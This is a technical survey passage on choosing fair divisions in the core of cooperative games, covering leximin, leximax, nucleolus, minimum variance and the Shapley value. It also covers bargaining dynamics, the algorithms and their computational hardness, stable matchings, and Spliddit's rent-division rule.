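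Azar and colleagues also study how a balanced outcome could come about. In their model, fixed pairs renegotiate one after another, each taking the current alternatives as given. Starting from even splits in the example market, u1's share goes from 35 to 65, then to 53.75, then to 50.9, and v2's share goes from 50 to 72.5, then to 78.1. The shares converge to their balanced levels, 50 and 80. The process converges from any starting point and in any order, provided that a balanced outcome exists for those pairs and no pair stops renegotiating. Their bound on the convergence time grows exponentially with market size, and the model does not explain how people found their partners.

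The two results differ because of how they treat u1's outside option, which is to trade with v2. In the product over all four agents, this option only sets a minimum for u1's share. In the pairwise version, u1 starts bargaining from it, so it raises u1's share even when no one would actually leave.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value gives each agent the average of what they add on arrival, taken over all possible orders of arrival. Agent v1 adds 60 when arriving last, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders. In 4 other orders, u1 is already there and v2 is not, so v1 adds 70. Otherwise v1 adds nothing. The average is (360 + 280)/24, or about 26.7.

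The full division is about (48.3, 31.7, 26.7, 63.3). Agents u2 and v2 get 95 together but can earn 100 on their own, so they would leave. The nearest core division is about (45.8, 34.2, 24.2, 65.8). This problem does not arise in convex games, because giving each agent what it adds when the agents join in any given order produces a core division, and so does averaging over all orders.

The Shapley value also gives a share to people who get nothing in the core. In the glove market, Ann gets everything in the core, but the Shapley value gives her two thirds and Bob and Carol a sixth each. It would also give a share to the sixth buyer in the horse market, whose zero share troubled Shapley and Shubik. But in the glove market Ann and Bob together get only five sixths and could earn 1 on their own, so they would reject the division if they could bargain freely.

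### Vazirani's comparison

Vazirani compares leximin, leximax, the nucleolus and the largest product by two criteria. A good rule should equalize individual shares as far as the core allows, without favouring either side of the market. It should also have a fast algorithm that works directly on the structure of the problem, without calling a general-purpose linear programming solver. He concludes that leximin and leximax are clearly the best.

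His evidence on equality is the spread in the example market, which is 60 for the nucleolus and 40 for the other three. The spread cannot separate those three, so the largest product loses only on computation. Its exact solution here is irrational, and u1's share solves the cubic equation

$$2a^3-285a^2+9500a-38500=0.$$

This rules out the kind of exact algorithm he wants. It matters much less to a market that needs prices to the nearest cent.

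Vazirani acknowledges that the nucleolus has a fast algorithm for assignment games, but he objects that it is hard to compute in several other games. Leximin and leximax are also hard to compute in some of those games, so Gangam and colleagues apply them there to a smaller part of the core. Vazirani does not make the same allowance for the nucleolus.

His comparison leaves out the midpoint of the two extreme points. He notes that any mixture of these points is in the core, but adds that its fairness properties are unclear. The midpoint has a simple fairness property, since it gives every agent a share exactly halfway between their worst and best core shares. It also treats the two sides alike and is easy to compute, because the extreme points are. By his own criteria it is a serious competitor, although it does not always equalize as much as the core allows.

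The spread is also a weak reason to group leximin and leximax together. Shapley and Shubik's 1971 paper describes a market with three sellers and three buyers of houses. In the best matching, seller 1 and buyer 2 together gain $8,000, seller 2 and buyer 3 gain $6,000, and seller 3 and buyer 1 gain $2,000.

| Rule | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
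| Leximin and midpoint | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Nucleolus | 4 | 5.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Leximax and minimum variance | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Seller 3 is essential, because the market would earn 15 instead of 16 without them. Leximax and minimum variance still give seller 3 nothing, whereas the nucleolus gives them $333 and leximin $500. Vazirani proves that leximin always pays every essential agent something. For someone who wants a fairness rule because the core can leave an individual with nothing, this guarantee is a better reason to choose leximin than the spread of payoffs.

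His first criterion favors equal individual shares, which largely decides the comparison with the nucleolus in advance. He explains the nucleolus's larger spread by the fact that it considers every group and gives no advantage to single agents. Its defenders see this as its purpose, because they want a division to reflect how much each group could achieve elsewhere. A criterion based on equal individual shares cannot show that they are wrong.

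### Where bargaining leads

Even if no one imposes a rule, some core divisions may emerge more often than others. Economists study this with models of recontracting, in which groups replace their agreements whenever the members prefer new ones. In *Recontracting and stochastic stability in cooperative games*, Newton (2012) proves that such a process reaches the core, without assuming that the game is convex or that people make random errors. He then adds rare mistakes, which can move people from one core division to another. Some divisions are harder to leave by mistake, and as mistakes become rarer, the process spends nearly all its time at these "stochastically stable" divisions. For a common class of utility functions, they are the ones that maximize the lowest utility, which is the first step of leximin.

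Sawa (2018), in *Stochastic stability under logit choice in coalitional bargaining problems*, reaches the first step of leximax instead. In each period, a randomly chosen group considers a random proposal, and the proposal takes effect if all members accept. Someone who has $s$ and is offered $s'$ accepts with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(s')/\eta}}{e^{u(s')/\eta}+e^{u(s)/\eta}},$$

where $u$ is the utility of money and $\eta$ measures how error-prone people are. When $\eta$ is small, people rarely accept a loss, and the more utility they would lose, the rarer it is. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, so the likeliest mistake is that the richest person gives up a dollar. The divisions that last longest are therefore those whose richest member is least rich.

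The two predictions differ in the earlier four-agent game with a total of 12. Newton's criterion selects a division close to (4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), and Sawa's selects one close to (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5). No one in Sawa's model cares about fairness, and changing how people make mistakes is enough to replace one fairness rule with another. The predictions agree in convex games, where leximin and leximax select the same division.

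Sawa's result depends on the assumption that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. If every dollar counted the same, the richest person would be no more likely than anyone else to give one up by mistake, and the model would not favour any core division over another. Sawa reports Compte and Jehiel's (2010) finding that farsighted bargainers reach the division with the largest product of payoffs, but adds that such results are sensitive to how often each person gets to propose.

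Newton's and Sawa's main results don't cover assignment games whose best matching includes more than one pair. They assume that some division gives every smaller group strictly more than its worth, but in every stable division of these games each matched pair gets exactly its own gain. Sawa has a second theorem for games in which several teams exist side by side. It applies to the example market if only buyer–seller pairs can form teams, and the selected divisions then approach the leximax division as the unit of money gets smaller.

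Nax and Pradelski (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games*, get the nucleolus in the same market. Their agents know nothing about one another's valuations. Each has an aspiration, the least they will accept. Two agents who meet at random form a pair if both expect to gain, and single agents gradually lower their aspirations. This process always ends in the core, but the point it reaches there depends partly on chance.

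Nax and Pradelski then add random shocks to what matched agents receive, with larger shocks less likely. A division lasts if only a large shock could break it up. The process therefore settles on the divisions that maximize the smallest margin by which any matched agent is better off than with their next-best option. Nax and Pradelski call these divisions the least core. In the example market, the smallest margin can be at most 20, and only (50, 20, 20, 80) achieves this.

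Nax and Pradelski call a stable division "equitable" if each matched pair splits the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs its members could get without breaking stability, given everyone else's shares. If v2 is 80, for example, u1 can be anything from 30 to 70, and halfway is 50. Thompson's midpoint is also halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs, but it lets everyone else's shares vary, so u1 can be anything from 10 to 70 and the midpoint is 40.

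Their theorem does not guarantee even this kind of equity, because the least core can contain several divisions. In the market with three sellers, seller 1 can receive between $3,667 and $4,333, and only the middle value, $4,000, splits the difference. Seller 2 always gets $5,667 of the $6,000 gained by trading with buyer 3, so an "equitable" outcome can give one partner seventeen times as much as the other.

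Klaus and Newton (2016), in *Stochastic stability in assignment problems*, find almost no selection among stable outcomes. They show that small deviations are enough to move a market from one stable outcome to another. If all mistakes are equally likely, no stable outcome is favored. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, some selection of payoffs is possible, but almost none remains when every agent has only one optimal partner, as in the example market. The disagreement with Nax and Pradelski seems to come from the size of the errors. A margin of 20 protects a division only if leaving it takes a large shock rather than a series of small mistakes.

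Other models do not single out a core division either. *Distributed Learning Dynamics Converging to the Core of B-Matchings* (Hamed and Shamma, 2024) extends the aspiration process to markets where agents can have several partners, and the process can stop at any core division. *"Greedy" Demand Adjustment in Cooperative Games* (Montero and Possajennikov, 2022) studies people whose most likely mistake is to ask for too much. In the glove market, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each demand ½. If Bob raises his demand, Ann can turn to Carol, and Bob has to back down. If Ann raises hers, Bob and Carol may both give way, because neither can earn anything without her. Repeated mistakes can therefore push Ann's share towards the 1 she gets in the core. When the core is not empty, this process favours core divisions in three-person games, but it does not choose among them.

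Azar and colleagues report that balanced outcomes, which come from the pairwise version of Nash bargaining, match data from laboratory experiments on exchange networks quite well. A chain of four people, in which each neighbouring pair can gain 1, shows clearly how these outcomes differ from those of the equalizing rules. Equal shares of ½ are stable there, so leximin, leximax and minimum variance all choose them, as does the midpoint. The balanced outcome gives ⅔ to each of the two people in the middle, who have a second possible partner, and ⅓ to each of the two at the ends. If bargainers behave as the balanced outcome predicts, people with better alternatives will get more than an equal share even when equal shares would be stable, and anyone who wants a more equal division will have to impose it.

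## How are the chosen divisions computed, and when is that hard?

The examples so far were easy to solve because their cores have only two free quantities. In an assignment game of any size, general-purpose methods can find the leximin, leximax and minimum variance divisions. For some other market games, nobody expects any of the three rules to have a method that is always fast.

### Leximin as a sequence of linear programs

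Leximin's first step is a linear program that finds the highest floor $t$ under the shares:

$$\max\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\ge t\ \text{ for every essential agent } i,\quad x \text{ in the core}.$$

In the example market, u2 and v1 together get at most 60, so the highest possible minimum share is 30. The method then fixes the shares of agents who cannot get more than 30, raises the minimum for everyone else, and repeats this until every share is fixed.

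The hard part is knowing which players' payoffs to fix. Suppose the market also contains the separate pair u3–v3, which can gain 200. The first program requires only that each player get at least 30, so a solver may give 30 to u3 and 170 to v3. Fixing u3 at 30 would be a mistake, because leximin gives both partners 100.

Gangam and colleagues solve this problem with the program's dual, generalizing a technique by Dritan Nace and James Orlin. The dual has a number $z_i\ge 0$ for each agent's floor constraint, and these numbers add up to 1. Each $z_i$ measures how fast the common floor would rise if agent $i$ alone could fall below it. If v1 could get a dollar less than the others' floor, the floor could rise by half a dollar to 30.5, so $z$ is ½ for v1. It is also ½ for u2 and zero for everyone else. An agent with a positive $z_i$ gets exactly the floor in every division that reaches it, so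 the method can fix that agent's payoff at the floor.

| Round | Highest floor | Agents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | u2, v1 |
| 2 | 40 | u1 |
| 3 | 70 | v2 |
| 4 | 100 | u3, v3 |

At least one $z_i$ is positive in each round, so each round fixes at least one agent's payoff and $n$ agents need at most $n$ programs. A zero $z_i$ does not prove that agent $i$'s payoff can rise. If it cannot, the next round gives the same floor again.

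Leximax works the same way but starts with the largest payoffs. Each program finds the lowest possible ceiling on the payoffs not yet fixed, and the method then fixes the payoffs of the agents who cannot go below it. In the market with the third pair, the ceilings are 100 for u3 and v3, 55 for u1 and v2, 45 for u2 and 15 for v1.

An assignment game with 1,000 traders on each side can have a million stability constraints, one for each buyer–seller pair, and the method may need up to 2,000 rounds. Other games have a constraint for every group, so a practical method adds group constraints only as needed.

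### Minimum variance as one quadratic program

Minimum variance needs only a single program:

$$\min\ \sum_i x_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x \text{ in the core}.$$

The objective is quadratic and convex, and the constraints are linear. Standard solvers handle such problems well, and the answer comes with a proof that anyone can check by hand. In the example market, attach a number $p$ to the pair u1–v1, $q$ to the pair u2–v2, and $r\ge 0$ to the outside offer of u1 and v2. A stable division has minimum variance if some choice of these numbers satisfies

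$$2u_1=p+r,\quad 2v_1=p,\quad 2u_2=q,\quad 2v_2=q+r,$$

where $r$ can be positive only if u1 and v2 get exactly 110. The division (47.5, 37.5, 22.5, 62.5) passes with $p=45$, $q=75$ and $r=50$. The value of $r$ also shows what stability costs in equality. If u1 and v2 could earn one more dollar together, the smallest possible sum of squares would rise by about 50.

These conditions are linear equations, so if the gains are rational numbers, the shares are too. Vazirani's objection to maximizing the product, that the solutions can be irrational, therefore doesn't apply here. When the best matching is unique, the program has one unknown for each matched pair, and every outside offer limits the difference between two unknowns. Such a program is the dual of a network flow problem with convex costs, for which operations researchers have fast algorithms that work directly on the network.

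### A leximin algorithm with a clock

Vazirani's algorithms for assignment games do not use a linear programming solver. The leximin algorithm starts from any core division and moves money between matched partners, keeping the matching fixed, until it reaches the leximin division.

A pair is tight when its two shares add up to exactly its gain. Every pair that belongs to some best matching is tight in every core division. The algorithm groups agents linked by such pairs into components. If the best matching is unique, each matched pair is its own component. To keep these pairs tight, the algorithm must lower the shares on one side of a component at the same rate as it raises those on the other. Vazirani calls this move rotation and proves that a component can rotate only if all its agents are essential. The shares in any other component are the same in every core division, so the algorithm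 freezes them at the start.

A clock keeps track of the floor. It starts at the smallest share of any essential agent and rises steadily. When it reaches the smallest share in a component, the component starts rotating so that its poorest agent keeps pace with the clock. It stops if the poorest agents on its two sides have the same share, because continuing would hurt one of them. An unmatched pair can also interrupt the rotation, when it is tight and about to receive less than it could earn. What happens next depends on the component at the other end of that pair:

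- If it has not started rotating, it joins the first component and the two rotate together.
- If it is already rotating, the two block each other and both stop.
- If it has stopped for good, the first component stops too.

Suppose the example market starts at the corner where u1 has 70, v2 has 100, and u2 and v1 have nothing. At time 0 both pairs begin rotating, so the shares of v1 and u2 rise while those of u1 and v2 fall. At time 30, u1 has 40 and v2 has 70, which together equal the 110 they could earn as a pair. Both rotations then stop, and the division is (40, 30, 30, 70).

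If the algorithm starts instead from the buyers' best division, (70, 60, 0, 40), the shares of u1 and v2 already sum to exactly 110. Only the pair u1–v1 contains a zero, so it starts rotating first. Any fall in u1's share must be matched by a rise in v2's, so the pair u2–v2 joins immediately and u2's share falls. The joint component stops when v1 and u2 both reach 30, which gives the same division as before.

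For leximax, the clock starts at the largest share and counts down. From the first corner, v2's share starts falling at 100, and u1's share starts falling with it at 70. Both stop at 55.

### When to link a tight pair

The algorithm must not link two components merely because a pair between them is tight, as Vazirani's Example 4 shows. In the best matching, u1–v1 can gain 100 and u2–v2 can gain 60. Outside it, u1–v2 can gain 100 and u1–v3 can gain 60. Agent v3 is unmatched, so it gets nothing in the core. At the start, u1 has 60, v1 has 40, u2 has 10 and v2 has 50, so u1–v3 is already tight.

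The clock starts at 10, with u2's share rising and v2's falling. When it reaches 20, v2 has 40, and u1 and v2 together have exactly 100. v2's share can't fall further unless u1's rises, so the pair u1–v1 has to join the rotation.

The correct rule links a tight pair only when the pair's total is about to fall below what it needs. Here u1's share is about to rise, so u1 and v3 would have more than they need, and the rule does not link them. The algorithm then continues until u2, v2 and v1 all have 30 and u1 has 70. If it instead linked every tight pair immediately, u1 would already be linked to v3, whose share can never change. The whole component would freeze, and the algorithm would end with 60, 40, 20 and 40 for u1, v1, u2 and v2.

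The smallest share is 30 under the correct rule and 20 under the faulty one. The faulty result is both the leximax and the minimum variance division of this market, so a programmer who checked only that it was stable and fairly equal could miss the error. The printed definition of the rule also has a slip in the case where the poorest agents are on the left side of a component. It refers to pairs that involve the left side, but the pairs at risk involve the right side, where shares are falling.

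The algorithm must also determine how much of a component to stop. In Example 5, four matched pairs form one component, where u1 and u4 on one side and v2 on the other have 20 each. Agent u1 can't gain, because raising u1's payoff would lower v2's through the tight pairs. Agent u4 can still rise to 30, which lowers the payoffs of v3 and v4, who have 40 each. Stopping the whole component would leave u4 at 20, so the algorithm stops only the part that links u1 to v2 and releases the rest.

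### How fast the algorithm is

Vazirani proves that the algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of steps depends on the number of agents and pairs but not on the size of the gains. With $n$ agents and $m$ pairs, the clock phase takes about $mn\log n$ steps. Most of the time is spent before that phase, sorting the pairs into those that belong to every best matching, only some, or none. His method solves a matching problem for each pair, which takes roughly $m^2$ steps in total, and he asks whether a faster way exists.

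Computing one best matching is enough. Given that matching and one core division, any other best matching differs from the first only along loops and chains of tight pairs. A standard graph search finds all of these in time proportional to the number of pairs. Once the first matching is computed, the clock phase is the slowest remaining part.

Linear programming and Vazirani's clock-based algorithm can both compute the leximin division of an assignment game in strongly polynomial time. For linear programming, this follows from Éva Tardos's 1986 result that linear programs whose constraint coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1 can be solved in strongly polynomial time, since the leximin programs for assignment games are of this kind. Vazirani's algorithm has the advantage of following the structure of the market, so one can see which outside offer stopped each agent's share from rising.

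### Adding minimum spread

Neither the leximin nor the leximax algorithm always finds the smallest spread. If the example market also has a separate pair that can gain only 2, each partner in that pair gets 1 under both rules. The spread then depends only on the largest share, and is 69 under leximin and 54 under leximax. If the extra pair can gain 200 instead, the largest share is 100 under both rules. The spread then depends only on the smallest share, and is 70 under leximin and 85 under leximax.

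Vazirani's November 2025 revision adds a strongly polynomial algorithm for minimum spread that combines partial runs of the leximin and leximax algorithms. Partial runs can be enough because, in an assignment game, some division with the smallest spread also has the highest possible floor. Suppose division $p$ has the smallest spread, but its smallest share is $\delta$ below that of division $r$, which has the highest possible floor. We can move each share in $p$ towards its value in $r$, by at most $\delta$.

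The new division is stable because no pair gets less in total than it does in both $p$ and $r$. If one partner gains the full $\delta$, the other loses at most $\delta$, so the pair has at least as much as in $p$. Otherwise both partners have at least as much as in $r$. The smallest share now equals the best floor, and the largest has risen by at most $\delta$, so the spread is no larger than before. One can therefore run the leximin clock until the poorest agent can rise no further, then lower the largest share as in leximax without letting anyone fall below that floor.

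### Games where finding the division is hard

In a max-flow game, each agent owns one pipe in a network, and a group's worth is the most that its pipes can carry from a source to a sink. Gangam and colleagues prove that finding the largest possible minimum payoff or the smallest possible maximum payoff in the core of such a game is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every such game would therefore also give fast methods for many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

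Their proof starts from exact cover, the puzzle of deciding whether some of the triples in a given list together contain every item exactly once. In 2002, Qizhi Fang and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network and a proposed division, so that some group can improve on the division exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Gangam and colleagues then adjust the network until the proposed division gives every pipe the same amount. No floor can be higher than the average share, and only equal division reaches it. The highest floor therefore equals the average exactly when equal division is stable, so a fast way to compute the highest floor would also solve the puzzle quickly.

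The same argument covers minimum variance, since the smallest variance in the core is zero exactly when equal division is stable. The computation is hard because it is hard to tell whether a division is in the core, meaning that no group has a reason to leave. This is easy in the assignment game, where only pairs need checking.

Gangam and colleagues prove the same theorem for their spanning-tree game. They prove a weaker result for b-matching games, where each agent can make several matches up to a personal limit, and report that later work has completed it. In a b-matching game, it is intractable to decide whether a given division is in the core, or whether it is the leximin or leximax division.

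These are worst-case results, and the computation is easy on some networks. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, study networks where every pipe has capacity 1 and some pipes are public, so that any group can use them. They cite a theorem by Hans Reijnierse and colleagues that the core consists of all mixtures of the minimum cuts (the smallest sets of pipes whose removal stops the flow) that contain no public pipes. If every minimum cut contains a public pipe, the core is empty and there is no division for the three rules to select. For that case, Lu and colleagues give a compact description of the least core, the set of divisions that minimize the worst-treated group's shortfall. One could run the linear programs for leximin, or the quadratic program for minimum variance, on that set instead.

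### Choosing only among dual solutions

Gangam and colleagues leave out the part of the core that makes computation hard. In all three of their games, the underlying optimization problem has a dual linear program, and every optimal dual solution gives a core division. They call the set of these divisions the Owen set, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who studied such divisions in 1975. The set is convex, so each rule again selects a single division.

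For pipes, a dual solution assigns a potential to each junction, from 1 at the source to 0 at the sink. A pipe's share is its capacity times the drop in potential along it, and only pipes that are full in every maximum flow can have a positive share. Along a chain of such pipes with a fixed total drop, equal shares are

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{total drop}}{\sum_e 1/c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the capacity of pipe $e$. The leximin algorithm finds the chain with the smallest $\alpha$, fixes the potentials along it, and repeats. For example, suppose one route consists of three pipes of capacity 1 and another of two. The three pipes get ⅓ each, and then the other two get ½ each.

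A version of the clock algorithm works for b-matching games if each agent's share changes in proportion to the number of matches they can make. For spanning trees, the method relies on the ellipsoid algorithm, which is fast in theory but not practical, as Gangam and colleagues acknowledge.

This restriction can defeat the purpose of a fairness rule, because the Owen set may contain only one division. This happens in a network like one of the paper's examples, where a pipe of capacity 10 leaves the source and feeds two pipes of capacity 1, each leading into another pipe of capacity 10 that ends at the sink. The network can carry at most 2. It also happens in a small b-matching game from the same paper, where u and v1 can each make two matches and v2 can make one. A match between u and v1 gains 1 and a match between u and v2 gains 3, so the best total is 4. In both games, the three rules give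 the same division when applied to the whole core.

| Game | Most equal core division | Only division in the Owen set |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes (first, two narrow, two last) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| b-matching (u, v1, v2) | 1.5, 1, 1.5 | 2, 0, 2 |

In the network, equal shares for the five owners are stable, but three of them receive nothing in the Owen set. In the b-matching game, v1 adds 1 to the total and could receive that full amount in the core, but receives nothing in the Owen set. The leximin division of the Owen set therefore cannot guarantee the poorest agent any fixed fraction of what the core allows.

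Gangam and colleagues defend the Owen set by arguing that only bottlenecks have negotiating power, since slightly reducing the capacity of any other pipe does not reduce the flow. But an owner who leaves takes the whole pipe. Removing the first pipe stops the flow, although a small cut in its capacity would not reduce it. In a footnote, they compare the habit of studying only the tractable part of a core to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look.

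### Convex games

In a convex game, all three rules choose the Dutta–Ray solution. This solution can be computed efficiently for some non-trivial, natural games, so Vazirani is wrong to write that it is not efficiently computable "for any non-trivial, natural game".

The solution is easy to compute for Dutta and Ray's worker-run firm. It is (8, 8, 5), where nobody gets more than 8 and whatever the workers produce above 8 covers the fixed cost. With a thousand workers, one would lower the cap until the amounts above it covered the cost, which takes little more than sorting the workers by output.

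There is also a fast method for convex games in general, provided one can quickly compute the worth of any given group. The step in Dutta and Ray's procedure that seems slow is finding the group with the highest average worth per member. The method starts with a guess $\lambda$ for that average and finds the group $S$ that maximizes $v(S)-\lambda|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of members. If the maximum is above zero, that group's average becomes the new guess and the search is repeated.

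In the game where agents 1 and 2 can earn 8 and all three can earn 9, a natural first guess for the highest average is 3, the average for the whole group. Subtracting 3 per member from each group's earnings leaves at most 2, for agents 1 and 2, so the next guess is their average, 4. Subtracting 4 per member leaves no group with more than zero, so 4 is the highest average. Each search for the maximum is fast in a convex game because it is equivalent to minimizing a submodular function, which Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed in 1981 can be done in polynomial time.

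Satoru Fujishige studied essentially the same problem in 1980, nine years before Dutta and Ray's paper. He worked with polymatroids, whose sets of bases have the same mathematical form as the core of a convex game. He proved that the lexicographically optimal base also has the smallest sum of squares, and gave a procedure for finding it. Later minimum-norm algorithms, which build on a 1976 method by Philip Wolfe, search for the smallest sum of squares directly. They combine core divisions that are easy to compute: line up the agents and pay each one what they add to the value of the group ahead of them.

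### Markets without side payments

All of these methods rely on the core being convex. It may not be convex when partners can't pay each other, for example when regulations fix salaries. In David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 model, the core is the set of stable matchings, in which no two agents would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. There are only finitely many stable matchings, and in general no matching lies halfway between two others.

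Suppose two trainee doctors prefer different hospitals, and each values the preferred hospital at 3 and the other at 1. Each hospital values the trainee who prefers it at 1 and the other trainee at 3. Giving both trainees their favourite hospital is stable, as is giving both hospitals their favourite trainee. In each case two agents get 3 and two get 1, so leximin, leximax, minimum variance and minimum spread all tie. The only way to break the tie is to favour one side. With side payments, every pair would have 4 to share and everyone could get 2. A coin toss between the two matchings gives everyone 2 on average, but two agents still end up with 1.

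Totals can also differ between stable matchings, so levelling down can occur again. Suppose the trainees value their favourite hospital at 9 and the other at 3, while the hospitals value their favourite trainee at 8 and the other at 4. The trainees' preferred matching gives (9, 9, 4, 4) and the hospitals' gives (8, 8, 3, 3). The first list is higher in every position. Leximin chooses it, but leximax chooses the second because 8 is less than 9, and minimum variance ties them because the gaps within each list are the same.

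Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm, in which one side proposes and the other provisionally accepts, finds only the two stable matchings that are each best for one side. Other methods can find the stable matchings in between. Vazirani notes that John Vande Vate and Uriel Rothblum described stable matchings as the corner points of a linear program. When nobody is indifferent between partners, a solver can therefore optimize any objective that adds up one number per matched pair.

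Leximin fits this form if the penalty for one person at each level of satisfaction is greater than the combined penalties of everyone at higher levels. Minimum spread requires solving a series of such programs, one for each possible pair of lower and upper limits on satisfaction. Each program minimizes the number of matched pairs in which someone falls outside the limits, and the limits are achievable when that number is zero. Minimum variance does not fit this form because the mean changes from one matching to another. Making the two sides' total satisfaction as equal as possible, a related goal, is NP-hard.

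## How have the rules worked in rent division, auctions and energy communities?

Spliddit, a non-profit website, proposes room assignments and rents to people who share an apartment. Since April 2015 it has applied the first step of leximin, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Researchers have simulated leximin in auctions and minimum variance in communities that share solar and wind power.

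### Rents as market prices

Suppose several tenants rent an apartment with one room each for a fixed total. A tenant's gain is what their room is worth to them minus its rent. A division is envy-free if no tenant would gain more from another room at that room's rent. With $v_{ij}$ for tenant $i$'s value for room $j$, $p_j$ for its rent, and rooms numbered so that tenant $i$ gets room $i$, this means

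$$v_{ii}-p_i\ \ge\ v_{ij}-p_j\quad\text{for all } i, j.$$

Envy-free rents meet the same condition as competitive prices in an assignment market, where each buyer prefers their own house at the going prices. *Robust Rent Division* (Peters, Procaccia and Zhu, 2022) derives envy-free rents from the dual of the assignment problem. Adding the same amount to every dual price doesn't change which room each person prefers, so one can shift the prices until they add up to the total rent.

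Suppose u1 and u2 from the example market become tenants, the two houses become their rooms, and the total rent is 100. Envy-freeness requires room 2 to cost between 40 and 100 more than room 1. The possible rents for rooms 1 and 2 therefore run from 30 and 70, which give their tenants gains of 40 and 30, to 0 and 100, which give gains of 70 and 0. Leximin, leximax and minimum variance all choose 30 and 70. In the original market they differed only in the overall price level, which the total rent now fixes.

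In rent division, the landlord's income does not count as a share, and no one threatens to leave with a room. Envy-freeness, itself a standard of fairness, limits how far shares can be equalized, whereas in the core the limit comes from bargaining power.

The rules can disagree when there are three tenants. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) includes a real case from Spliddit with a total rent of $2,935.

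| Value of | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 2,227 | 708 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 258 | 1,378 | 1,299 |
| Tenant 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 935 |

The best matching gives each tenant the room with their own number, for a total gain of $1,605. An equal split of $535 each is not envy-free. Tenant 2 values room 3 at $364 more than tenant 3 does, so tenant 2 would want to switch rooms unless tenant 2's gain is at least $364 larger than tenant 3's.

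| Rule | Tenant 1's gain | Tenant 2's gain | Tenant 3's gain | Rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 414 | 778 | 414 | 1,813; 600; 521 |
| Minimum variance | 535 | 717 | 353 | 1,692; 661; 582 |
| Leximax | 656 | 656 | 292 | 1,571; 722; 643 |

The gap between the largest and smallest gain is $364 in every row. Gal and colleagues use the first and last divisions to show that minimizing this gap does not determine a single set of rents, but they do not note that the last is the leximax division. Tenant 3 would pay about $121 more per rent period under leximax than under leximin.

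### Why the worst-off rule also gives the smallest gap

Gal and colleagues call Spliddit's rule "maximin" and prove that it always makes the gap between the largest and smallest gain as small as possible. The reason is easiest to see in terms of gains. Writing $u_i$ for tenant $i$'s gain, the envy-free condition becomes

$$u_i-u_j\ \ge\ v_{ij}-v_{jj}.$$

If $i$ values $j$'s room more than $j$ does, $i$ must be ahead of $j$ by at least the difference.

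In the maximin division, a chain of these required leads, each met exactly, connects every tenant above the minimum gain to someone at the minimum. If some tenants had no such chain, they could all pay slightly more rent and the others slightly less, which would raise the smallest gain without making anyone envious. The gap between the largest and smallest gains therefore equals the sum of the required leads along a chain. Every envy-free division must respect the same leads, so none can have a smaller gap.

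These chains also explain why Spliddit needs only the first step of leximin. Once the minimum gain is as high as possible, each tenant has exactly the least that their chain allows, and nobody can have more because the total gain is fixed. Ahmet Alkan, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale proved in 1991 that the maximin gains are unique.

Running the chains in the other direction shows that leximax also produces the smallest gap, but minimum variance does not always. Suppose five tenants have an average gain of 50, the first must be 10 ahead of the second and third, and the fourth must be 10 ahead of the fifth. Minimum variance gives gains of about (56.7, 46.7, 46.7, 55, 45), with a gap of 11.7, although (56, 46, 46, 56, 46) has a gap of 10.

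The theorem fails when the fairness rule covers both sides of a market. In the example market with an extra pair that can gain only 2, leximin leaves a larger spread than leximax because no chain connects v2 to that pair, so whatever v2 gives up goes to its partner, u2. In rent division, by contrast, tenants can pass money to anyone, since a higher rent for one room lowers the others.

### What Spliddit's users thought

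Gal and colleagues analysed Spliddit's 2015 records for 1,303 apartments with two to four tenants. They compared maximin with an arbitrary envy-free division, which a solver returned when given no objective to optimize. Maximin narrowed the gap between the largest and smallest gain by 9% of the total rent on average, and raised the smallest gain by 4% of the rent. Both measures improved in more than 90% of the apartments.

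The researchers then emailed 344 people who had used the site in 2015, and 46 took part for $10 each. Each participant saw two divisions of their own apartment in random order, one maximin and one arbitrary. Both assigned the rooms in the same way, and only the rents could differ. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the other tenants' names and altered their values by up to 15%. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how happy they were with their own room and rent, and how fair the result was to the others.

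In one apartment, the arbitrary division gave the three tenants gains of $21, $186 and $825, while maximin gave each of them $344. The tenant who gained $21 commented, "It looks like I am overpaying." Participants rated maximin significantly higher on both questions, whether they had one, two or three housemates. A shorter paper with the same title, also by Gal, Mash and colleagues, reports an average difference of more than one point.

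The study is unusual because people judged rent divisions for their own homes instead of a laboratory exercise. But only 13% of those invited took part, and the study compared maximin with a division that made no attempt at equality. The results favour equalizing gains over leaving them to chance, but give little evidence about which equalizing rule is best. In many of the apartments maximin gave everyone the same gain, so leximax and minimum variance would have chosen the same rents. This always happens with two tenants, as in 698 of the 1,303 apartments. Spliddit requires each tenant's values to add up to the rent, which makes an even split of two tenants' gains envy-free.

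Equal gains can also mean very unequal rents. If one tenant would pay the entire rent for room 1 and the other likes both rooms equally, maximin charges the first tenant ¾ of the rent and the second ¼. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that the first tenant may find this unfair. Another rule from the 1991 paper is based on payments instead of gains and charges each tenant half. The second tenant then gains nothing, and the gap between the tenants' gains is as large as envy-freeness allows.

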